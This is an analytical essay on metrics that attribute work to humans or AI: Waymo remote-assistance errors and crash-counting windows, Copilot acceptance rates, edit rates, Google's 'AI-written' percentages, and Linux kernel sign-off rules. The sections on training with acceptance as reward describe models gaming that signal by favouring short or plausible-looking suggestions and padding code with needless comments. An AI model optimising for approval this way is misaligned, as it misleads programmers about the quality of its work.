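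Journalists have blamed different actors. The Reuters headline *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) presents the robotaxis as the offenders. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet (2026) attributed the pass to "a remote assistance error". In a later article, School Bus Fleet wrote that the NTSB had determined that a human safety operator "failed to intervene" after the system misjudged the scene. That does not match the NTSB's preliminary account, in which the assistant intervened by answering the question wrongly. The later wording implies that the assistant had a safety driver's duty to watch and step in, which Waymo says its assistants do not have.

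Markey's staff used the case to ask whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the staff's licensing complaint concerns Waymo's overseas workers. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them too.

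The Austin case also suggests why a car might follow dangerous advice, although all seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a car can detect such a conflict only if it has its own evidence, and it asks for help when that evidence is unclear. The Austin car apparently could not tell whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer "No".

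The power to reject advice is probably more useful for preventing collisions. If a child had stepped out, the car could have detected the child and braked, whatever the assistant had said about the bus. In its filing for a school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo similarly noted that during earlier violations, the sensors for avoiding people kept working as its cars passed buses.

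That recall concerned only a software fault. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus, calculate that they might be blocking it, and move out of its way. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Eight weeks later, the Austin car acted on an assistant's answer and passed the bus, which was the same kind of violation but possibly had a different cause.

NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the fix worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. If NHTSA counts the January pass among them, a human assistant's wrong answer will be part of the evidence that the update failed. That could still be fair, since better software might not have needed the assistant's help. NHTSA says it will also look into the causes, and the assistant's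 part should matter in that inquiry.

### How many seconds before a crash?

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if the driving system was active within 30 seconds of the crash. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* explains that the order applies to both automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance. NHTSA kept the 30-second window when it amended the order in June 2025, but changed which crashes are serious enough to report. Tesla uses a shorter window in its own safety statistics, counting a crash if its driver-assistance system was active within five seconds of impact.

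Looking only at the moment of impact would miss important cases. In June 2022 NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had struck emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. Recording those crashes as human driving would have been absurd, since a driver can do very little in under a second. Tesla's five-second window would still include a crash that followed a last-second shutdown, although some critics suspected that Autopilot switched off to keep crashes out of Tesla's figures.

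In a hypothetical crash, a car is travelling at 65 mph with its Level 2 system on. The system loses track of the lane markings, sounds a warning and switches off. The driver looks up from a phone, takes the wheel and brakes too late. The car hits a stopped lorry eight seconds and about 230 metres after the system switched off.

| Counting rule | Was the system on within the window? | How the crash is counted |
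|---|---|---|
| In control at impact | No | Human driving |
| Five seconds | No | Human driving |
| 30 seconds | Yes | Driver assistance in use |

If the system had switched off four seconds before impact, the five-second rule would have produced the opposite result, even if the driver had behaved the same way. None of the rules can establish who was at fault, since an attentive driver might have stopped within eight seconds and a better system might have kept track of the lane.

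A long window also includes crashes that have little to do with the technology. For example, a driver might switch the system off to leave a motorway, then run a red light and crash 25 seconds later. That is acceptable for a regulator that wants to see every crash in which the system might have played a part and can discard the irrelevant ones afterwards. But a company's total based on a five-second window isn't directly comparable with a federal total based on a 30-second window.

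NHTSA sorts reported crashes by the type of automation that companies say was engaged. It warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. A crash could therefore be in the wrong category even if everyone agreed about the timing.

With a driverless car, the window rarely matters, because the system is normally on throughout the trip. A crash counts toward the automated-driving total even if a remote assistant gave the car bad advice ten seconds earlier. NHTSA's record of an earlier school-bus incident, from its first investigation of the problem, has a similar gap. NHTSA noted that Waymo's automated system was operating the car with no safety operator in it, but not whether anyone was helping remotely.

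### Why California took Waymo off its freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events the DMV cited. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

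California's rules allow the DMV to act against a permit when it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV found an imminent hazard, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A DMV spokesperson said workers and equipment were present in those zones (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

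The DMV's stated reasons were thus particular incidents, their repetition after attempted fixes, and the danger to people working on the road. It cited no rate of remote assistance or of any other human help. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the DMV still issued the order. A fleet can have a low average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles and still be dangerous to a road crew in a closed lane.

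Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated July, it listed six events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in May in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In the May events, the cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said its software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving the same month.

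A rate of human help might have been misleading here, because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone would not request help with it. Waymo's remedy also included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a zone. The filing classifies the remedy as software and doesn't give a figure for how often assistants would be involved. If cars had later left these zones more safely, outsiders could not have known how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from more human help.

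The incursions continued, and Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that the filings list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault and had already stopped offering freeway trips nationwide.

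The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Here too, a person gave an instruction shortly before the event, and the company recorded the problem as a fault in its automated driving system. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

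Before reopening freeways to Waymo's driverless system, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

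## What does the acceptance rate of AI code suggestions measure?

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Programmers usually accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The rate is based on a programmer who is already writing code, whereas California's counts are based on a car that drives itself. Much of what outsiders know about the rate comes from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that sells the coding assistant Copilot.

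### From a pause to a keystroke

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket, then pauses. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes what Copilot did at such moments. A plug-in in the code editor checked whether a suggestion made sense there, for instance by making sure the cursor was not in the middle of a word. If so, it sent some of the surrounding code to a language model. If the programmer had moved on before the model was ready, the plug-in dropped the request. Otherwise, it could display the model's continuation in grey, and the suggestion counted as shown.

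A programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, which appears as grey text, and dismisses it by pressing Escape or typing something else. Typing something else doesn't require a decision about the suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a separate cancel rate for deliberate dismissals, because a programmer who presses Escape or clicks away is more likely to be annoyed than one who keeps typing. The ordinary acceptance rate counts both kinds of dismissal as suggestions not accepted.

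Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, counted these events for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks.

| Stage | Average per user | Share of an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might be appropriate | 13,085 | – |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 14% of those moments |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% of those accepted |
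| Accepted and wholly unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% of those accepted |

The denominator of the 27% acceptance rate excludes the 86% of moments when Copilot displayed nothing, so the company that builds the tool strongly influences the rate by choosing when to show suggestions.

### Who gets the credit for a high rate?

GitHub's guide for customers says that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful". This treats a high rate as a fact about the suggestions, even though the programmer is the default actor, who accepts them, and the tool is an adviser. The guide also recommends using acceptance trends to find out whether developers trust Copilot's output. GitHub's advice on reading the dashboard adds that a falling rate may point to "mismatched suggestions or workflow friction".

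Usefulness and trust are different, and trust can be misplaced. A team's acceptance rate will rise if it stops reading the suggestions it accepts. If another team starts reading more carefully and finds more faults, its rate will fall, and a manager following GitHub's advice would look for a problem with the suggestions or the setup.

The rate also varies widely between people using the same tool. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues watched 21 programmers use Copilot and found individual acceptance rates from 14.3% to 60.7%. Their tasks differed, which probably explains some of the spread. Among American users in the GitHub data, the rate was 21.2% during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that the hour mattered little, and that people accepted a larger share of suggestions when coding at their usual times. The model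 was the same throughout, so these differences came from the users and their work.

### Accepting more and feeling productive

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which usage figures matched programmers' own sense of their productivity. GitHub emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview who had agreed to receive messages. About 12% gave answers that the team could match to usage records. These respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

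Of all the measures tested, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This means that about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity (0.24 squared) goes along with the acceptance rate. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had zero correlation with the score.

The researchers were surprised that survival mattered so little, but they reasonably suggest that a rough suggestion the programmer can tinker with may help more than a perfect but obvious line. This is a reason not to treat every later edit as a failure of the tool. Possibly, people who like Copilot also accept its suggestions more readily and rate it more highly. The survey can't separate these explanations. The paper's abstract nonetheless states that acceptance "drives developers' perception of productivity", while the limitations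 section says the team could investigate only correlation. In that section, the researchers also imagine a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident and who gets no more done as a result.

They recommend the rate for coarse monitoring, such as comparing small changes to the same model, and warn against making it the only criterion of quality. A correlation of 0.24 justifies little more than that. It gives little support to GitHub's current advice that steady use and a rising acceptance rate together indicate "growing trust and value".

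GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that splitting each suggestion in half would probably turn one acceptance into two without helping anyone. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code.

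### What the Tab key doesn't record

A programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion without having read the code. Mozannar and colleagues had participants work on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watch their screen recordings and label what they had been doing. In 61 segments, participants said they had accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and meant to check it later.

Programmers had sensible reasons to accept Copilot's suggestions before checking them. Editors colour the parts of a program to make it easier to read, but the suggestions stayed grey until the programmer accepted them. Copilot also sometimes suggested code one line at a time. In one example, it suggests a line that uses a function called "cost" before suggesting the function itself, so nobody could judge the first line without waiting for the rest.

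Participants went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. For many of the unchecked suggestions, then, the review began only after the programmer pressed Tab to accept. Some programmers may have put off checking because the code looked doubtful, so the delay itself may not have caused the edits. The study was small, and participants may have been more careful than usual because they knew they would have to account for what they did. An acceptance rate doesn't include the time they spent checking suggestions, which averaged 22.4% of their total, more than any other activity and well above the 14% they spent writing new functionality.

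The rate also doesn't measure whether the code was correct. GitHub gives an example in which its model wrote "dataet" instead of "dataset". If a programmer presses Tab to accept that line, the log records one acceptance, whether they fix the typo right away or miss it and the program fails.

Rejections are ambiguous too. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a finding that developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions and calls this a "high rate of unhelpful suggestions". But a developer can read a suggestion, take the idea from it and type a better version, in which case the log records a rejection even though the tool helped.

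Third, the acceptance rate omits whether accepted suggestions survive. Using the averages in the table above, GitHub could have reported that users accepted 27% of suggestions, that they accepted 20% and left them mostly unchanged for ten minutes, or that they accepted 13% and left them completely unchanged for ten minutes. The ten-minute cut-off is arbitrary, and the researchers tried four different cut-offs. They expected that an accepted suggestion would at some point become just part of the code, and that later changes to it would not be evidence about Copilot.

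Even "accepting" needs a definition when suggestions can appear in a chat window as well as in inline grey text. The acceptance rate on GitHub's usage dashboard covers only inline completions, but customers can also export a wider count of acceptances that includes code from chat. The table applies GitHub's published rules to some simple cases.

| What happens | Acceptances counted |
|---|---|
| A programmer clicks the Copy button on a block of code in the chat | 1 |
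| A programmer selects the same block and presses Ctrl+C | 0 |
| One prompt produces four blocks and the programmer inserts one of them | 1, against 4 outputs generated |
| An agent writes 200 lines directly into five files | 0 |

These rules count code as accepted when a programmer clicks Copy, even if only to show a colleague its flaws, but not when a programmer copies it with Ctrl+C and puts it into the company's payment system. GitHub can't easily observe what people do with copied code, so it has to use some rule of this kind. As a result, two teams can have different acceptance counts just because they copy code in different ways.

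### When there is nothing to accept

The last row of the table shows the largest gap. Copilot can work as an agent, which plans a task from a person's instruction and edits files as it goes. According to GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, the agent "does not follow a 'suggest then accept' flow". GitHub therefore leaves the agent's file edits out of its suggestion-based metrics and counts the lines added and deleted instead. A sample record in the guide has 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted and zero acceptances. The agent never offered the programmer a suggestion to accept, so the zero doesn't mean that they disliked the code.

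A programmer might accept four of ten inline suggestions in a day while an agent writes 2,000 lines of code. The acceptance rate for that day is 40%, and it covers none of the agent's work. If the programmer gives the agent more work the next month, the rate could stay at 40% while covering a smaller share of the code.

The agent's edit is also already in the file, so the programmer now has to act to remove it rather than to accept it. *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, a page in the manual for Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes how the software can record that decision. It can count the agent edits that people accepted or rejected, down to individual blocks of changed lines, and score how much of the code remained. This recording is off by default, and GitHub's dashboards do not include these counts.

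GitHub's code generation dashboard instead divides changed lines into "user-initiated" and "agent-initiated" changes. User-initiated changes are lines "suggested or manually added by users" through completions and the insert, copy and apply actions in chat. Agent-initiated changes are lines that agents automatically add or delete "on behalf of users" in edit, agent and custom modes. The user-initiated definition is oddly worded, since Copilot, not the user, makes the suggestions. Read literally, it might also include suggested lines that nobody accepted.

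The word "initiated" is misleading here. When a programmer asks an agent to build a login page, GitHub counts the prompt as a user-initiated interaction and the resulting lines as agent-initiated changes, even though the programmer started the work. The label on the code identifies how the lines got into the file. The definition includes the phrase "on behalf of users", which shows that the agent works for a person, but the chart's name leaves it out. A manager who sees "80% agent-initiated" could easily conclude that agents are deciding what to build, or quote the figure as the share of code written by AI.

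GitHub's descriptions of the split appear to conflict. A post on its community forum, *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview*, puts the chat panel's edit and custom modes in the user-initiated class, whereas GitHub's definitions from April 2026 put them in the agent-initiated class. GitHub's *Track Copilot code generation metrics in a dashboard* (2025), the launch announcement of 5 December, already listed edit, agent and custom modes as agent-initiated, so GitHub hadn't moved them.

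The forum post seems to classify lines by the type of event recorded. Lines are user-initiated if a programmer in edit mode copies a block from the chat panel, but agent-initiated if Copilot writes the same block directly into the file. The same code from the same prompt can therefore fall into either class, depending on whether a person made the last click.

The counting rules do change in other ways. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced an update in July to the reports, which until then had always shown zero suggested lines for the command-line version of Copilot. A company comparing June with August could see suggested lines jump even if no programmer had changed their habits.

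GitHub has also started to sort programmers by which tools they use. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* describes users who "graduate" through phases called "code first", "agent first" and "multi-agent". A programmer who accepts hundreds of completions a week but never uses an agent stays in the first phase, even though accepting good suggestions was once the sign that Copilot was succeeding. GitHub's current rules also count automatic code reviews as agent use, so a company that has Copilot review everyone's work automatically could move its programmers into "agent first" without any of them choosing to use an agent.

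### Training a model to be accepted

A user's decision to accept or reject an inline code suggestion can also be training data. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses these decisions to train its suggestion model through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries different actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' responses and is ready to train again within two hours.

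In the post's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual scoring is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

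The company can choose any threshold. For a threshold t, it would award 1 − t for an acceptance and subtract t for a rejection, so a suggestion with probability p of being accepted would score p − t on average. With t at 50%, a model that estimated its chances accurately would have an acceptance rate of at least 50%, even if it was no better at writing code than before. Copilot seems to have had a threshold too. Jackson and colleagues report an outside analysis from 2022 which found that Copilot skipped suggestions scoring below 15% on a filter. Their best guess is that the filter predicted acceptance.

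Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor doesn't give the rates themselves, but if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new model would show 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303. They would get almost the same number of suggestions they wanted and about 213 fewer they didn't want.

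Withholding 210 of the 700 unwanted suggestions would have raised the rate by 27%, so this alone could account for nearly all of the improvement. The new model may also have written better code in some places and missed good opportunities in others, but we can't tell from the two published figures. The main metric in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* would help, because it divides the symbols that completion inserts by all the symbols written. A tool that raised its acceptance rate only by showing fewer suggestions would not improve on that measure.

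Fewer suggestions give a programmer fewer occasions to judge the AI's work. For inline completion, this is mostly a benefit. When the tool suggests nothing, the programmer writes the code and makes all the decisions, and Mozannar and colleagues' figures suggest that checking suggestions takes a lot of time. An agent that asks for permission less often is different because it goes ahead with the work anyway.

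The greater risk is in the suggestions that are still shown, because a model scored on Tab presses gets the same score for code that the programmer read carefully as for code that merely looked right. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used data from 535 programmers to test a system that hides suggestions they would probably reject. The system could hide a significant fraction of the rejected suggestions, but using acceptance as the reward for deciding what to display could also lower the quality of the suggestions. GitHub's experience with short, simple suggestions also supports this concern.

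GitHub's figures for its newer model are better evidence of improvement than Cursor's. The acceptance rate rose by 12%, and the number of characters that users both accepted and kept rose by 20%, which is hard to achieve by showing fewer suggestions. The number of characters kept can also mislead, because people often leave harmless text in place. GitHub says that an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions and added too many comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores, so the company had to start penalising the model for unnecessary ones.

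## What do edit rates and "AI-written" percentages say about who wrote the code?

GitHub's count of the characters that programmers keep is close to an edit rate. An edit rate suits agents better than an acceptance rate does, because people can still change code that they never had to accept. But there are at least three ways to calculate an edit rate, and they can give very different numbers for the same edits.

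### Three edit rates for ten lines

Suppose an online shop needs a function that adds up a basket, takes $5 off large orders and gives members a further 10% off. An agent writes these ten lines:

```
def total(prices, member):
    # Add up the basket
    subtotal = 0
    for price in prices:
        subtotal += price
    if subtotal > 50:
        subtotal -= 5
    if member:
        subtotal *= 0.9
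    return subtotal
```

The shop's offer starts at exactly $50, so the programmer changes ">" to ">=" on line six. They also delete the comment on line two, then merge the function into the shop's software. Two weeks later the shop raises both discounts, and a colleague changes the 5 to an 8 and the 0.9 to 0.85.

| Form of edit rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs changed | 1 function changed before merging, out of 1 delivered | 100% |
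| Edit distance in lines | 1 line rewritten and 1 deleted before merging, out of 10 | 20% |
| AI lines surviving after 30 days | 6 lines identical to the draft, out of 10 | 60% |

The share of outputs changed is the crudest, since a one-character fix counts the same as a complete rewrite.

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and it depends on the unit being counted. Many tools for comparing versions of code show a rewritten line as one deletion and one addition, which would make the distance here three lines instead of two. If the unit is characters, the bug fix adds 1 and deleting the comment removes 19, ignoring the spaces before it. The bug fix is therefore only 5% of the distance, even though it is the only edit that affects what customers pay.

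The survival figure depends on when it is measured. After seven days it would have been 80%, because the colleague had not yet edited the code. The later edits followed a change in the shop's prices, so they are not evidence that the agent made a mistake.

All three forms make the AI the default actor, whereas an acceptance rate gives that role to the human. If nobody edits the ten lines, the agent gets credit for a perfect draft. Anything a person does to them appears as a correction.

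### Why might an edit rate be low?

The draft may have been good. But if the programmer had been in a hurry and merged the function without reading it, all the rates measured at merging would have been zero, the best possible figure, even though a customer with a $50 basket would have paid $5 too much.

Programmers can also edit code by prompting again. Suppose the programmer spots the same bug but tells the agent to start the offer at exactly $50 and remove the comment, rather than making the changes by hand. The merged file is identical, and the programmer made the same two decisions, but a tool that counts only hand-typed changes would record no human edits.

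Experienced programmers do work this way, including Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and leads development of its kernel. The Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), reports that he ends every session with a clean-up pass that takes a couple of hours to run and includes checking that the code matches the comments. Torvalds orders this revision and the AI tool carries it out, so a count of human edits could miss all of it.

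An edit rate also leaves out everything that happened before the draft. Someone had to tell the agent about the $50 threshold and the members' discount. Perhaps the agent first proposed a database to hold every possible discount, and the programmer rejected it as far too elaborate for two rules. That may have been the most important decision anyone made about this function, and it could have saved the shop from maintaining hundreds of lines of code. Neither an edit rate nor any other count of lines would reflect that decision, because those lines were never written.

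### Google's 75%

Companies more often publish an AI-written share, the percentage of new code they attribute to AI. This measures the AI's contribution, and the human share is whatever remains.

Google has the best-known series of "AI-written" percentages. The AI-generated share of its new code was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, and chief executive Sundar Pichai announced the 75% figure on 22 April 2026. Google describes this code as generated by AI and then reviewed by engineers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also says the code is subject to engineers' approval.

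That description includes the AI writing the code and the engineer checking it, but not the engineer deciding what the code should do and telling the AI to write it. Pichai did mention that role elsewhere in the announcement. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Pichai described a shift toward "truly agentic workflows" in which engineers orchestrate systems that carry out complex tasks. "Engineers directed AI to write 75% of our new code" might describe the same work just as accurately.

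Google did not explain in the announcement, as these outlets report it, how it counts. That leaves several things open:

- whether the unit is characters, lines or whole changes
- whether an accepted inline suggestion counts in the same way as a file written by an agent
- who gets the credit for a line that the AI drafted and a person altered
- whether Google counts code when the AI writes it or when an engineer merges it
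- whether routine conversions of old code count as new code

The shop's function shows how much the third question can matter. After the programmer's edits, nine lines remained, one of them altered. If the altered line counts as human, AI wrote 89% of the merged function. If a line belongs to whoever first drafted it, AI wrote 100%. If AI gets credit only for functions that no person touched, it wrote 0%.

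The last question could matter too, because conversions can involve a lot of code. Pichai's example of progress was a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished together six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. If agents rewrite 7,500 lines in a migration while engineers type 2,500 lines of new features, AI has written 75% of the code, but people may have written everything customers notice.

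The trend in these percentages is better evidence than their level. If Google kept the same counting rule throughout, a rise from 25% to 75% in 18 months almost certainly reflects a large change in how its engineers work. If Google started counting agents' output partway through, some of the rise could come from that change.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. The figures in this table come from Jacobs, except those from the software company Sonar's survey, which EconoTimes describes.

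| Organisation | Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | New code |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Meta, target for late 2025 | 55% | Code changes in certain groups that are "agent-assisted" |
| Meta, target for early 2026 | 65% | Engineers in some teams who use AI to write more than 75% of their code |
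| Sonar's survey, for 2025 | 42% on average | Code that respondents estimated AI had generated or significantly assisted |

Meta's later target is a percentage of engineers, so very different shares of AI-written code could meet it. Suppose every engineer produces the same amount of code and Meta exactly meets its target, with 65% of engineers having AI write more than 75% of their code. If those engineers barely pass 75% and the others never use AI, AI writes about 49% of the total. If those engineers have AI write everything and the others stop just short of 75%, AI writes about 91%.

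Targets also give engineers a reason to have AI type code they would otherwise have typed themselves. Jacobs reports that Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. An engineer who already knows which character to change might then ask an agent to change it, which would raise the AI-written share without giving the AI any decision to make.

### Two headlines about the same engineers

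In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had written more than 75% of its production code (the code in its working products and systems), but that autonomous agents had produced only 11.9% of its code changes, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The first figure is a share of code and the second is a share of changes, each of which may contain many lines. Imagine 100 changes of 100 lines each, with the percentages rounded:

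| Kind of change | Changes | Lines AI wrote | Lines people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent worked alone | 12 | 1,200 | 0 |
| A person steered or contributed | 88 | 6,300 | 2,500 |
| Total | 100 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

AI wrote 75% of these lines, and people took part in 88% of the changes. A journalist could accurately write "AI writes three-quarters of Google DeepMind's code" or "Humans still needed for nearly nine in ten code changes", or report that the autonomous share had grown by 59% since April.

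The figures also assign credit by opposite rules. The AI-written share credits the AI with every line it produced, however closely a person directed it. The autonomous share gives the AI no credit for a change if a person steered it at all, even if the AI wrote every line.

Even together, the two figures don't show what engineers do day to day. The 88 changes in the table could come from a lab where people type about 28 lines of nearly every change, or from one where they write 25 changes entirely by hand and only give instructions for the other 63. "Steer or contribute" covers both a one-sentence prompt and a week of joint work. "Autonomous" doesn't necessarily mean that no person was involved, either. If Google's statement about engineers' review also applies to the autonomous 11.9%, a person approved those changes too.

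Google DeepMind's statements about how much AI contributes to its progress have differed. According to Decrypt, the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. Kavukcuoglu's claim is compatible with people steering 88% of code changes, since help under human direction still counts. It is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up, but neither code percentage can resolve that conflict, because the amount of code a lab writes doesn't measure its research progress.

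### Who answers for the code?

The Linux kernel project assigns responsibility without calculating anyone's share of the code. Each patch, or proposed change, must include a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the declaration. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant may find a bug, write the fix and test it, but it "must never send anything itself". According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of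 a 2025 meeting where senior maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome.

A contributor therefore has the same duties whether they used AI for one line or a thousand. This fits Porter and colleagues' view that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. It also means the maintainers know whom to ask when a patch breaks something.

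The sign-off is weak evidence of how the contributor worked. Someone can sign off a thousand lines in a few seconds, just as the reviewer in the 1,000-change log could approve 970 drafts without reading them. But a contributor who signs off promises to answer for the code, even if they haven't read it.

AI now helps review patches too. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews Linux kernel patches, and reports that developers have secured a budget for using Meta's AI models. They run several models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Even if an AI drafted a patch and other AIs checked it, the person who signed it would still be responsible. Posch adds that most open-source projects have instead banned or severely restricted AI contributions because of concerns about quality, copyright and licensing,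 but gives no figures.

### Should the AI's name go on the commit?

For much of 2026 the kernel project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted commits (changes recorded in the project's permanent history) with an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool and its model version. The tag was separate from the sign-off and did not transfer any responsibility to the AI.

Maintainers soon began to argue about the disclosure requirement. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained on 1 July that the project's history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Christian Brauner preferred to end disclosure altogether but proposed a compromise, replacing the model's name with "LLM" (large language model), which would still alert reviewers who wanted to take special care. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement, arguing that not everyone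 followed it, although many people tried to in good faith, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked Layton not to do this. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, and that a contributor who lied about using AI would be to blame for the lie. Another developer valued the tag as a way to start a conversation about how someone had used AI, and to point people who misbehaved to the rules.

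David Hildenbrand saw some merit in that but found the tag of little help in daily work. When it was missing, Hildenbrand (2026) could not tell whether a contributor had used AI, and when it was there, he could not tell how. A contributor who asked an AI to tidy a comment would have added the same tag as one who let it design the whole patch. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a remedy in the thread begun by Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. Ryabitsev had taught an agent to add notes such as "design, codegen, tests" ("codegen" means writing the code). These notes would record some of the work that edit rates miss, since a patch marked only "codegen" would suggest that a person had done the design. They would still depend on contributors' honesty, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted in the same thread that at least one maintainer was removing the tags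 from patches before applying them.

The *Corporate Linux* post gives two other reasons for labelling AI-generated code. Without labels, nobody can easily find out whether such code introduced a serious defect. The blogger also argues that unlabelled code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, because the licence relies on copyright and the US Copyright Office expects people who register a partly AI-generated work to identify the human parts. The blogger concedes that case law has not settled the question.

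The old tag would not have done much about either concern, though both are reasonable. It applied to a whole patch, so it could not show which lines a person had written. And if many AI users left it off, comparing tagged and untagged patches would mean comparing people who disclosed their use of AI with everyone else, including AI users who did not disclose it.

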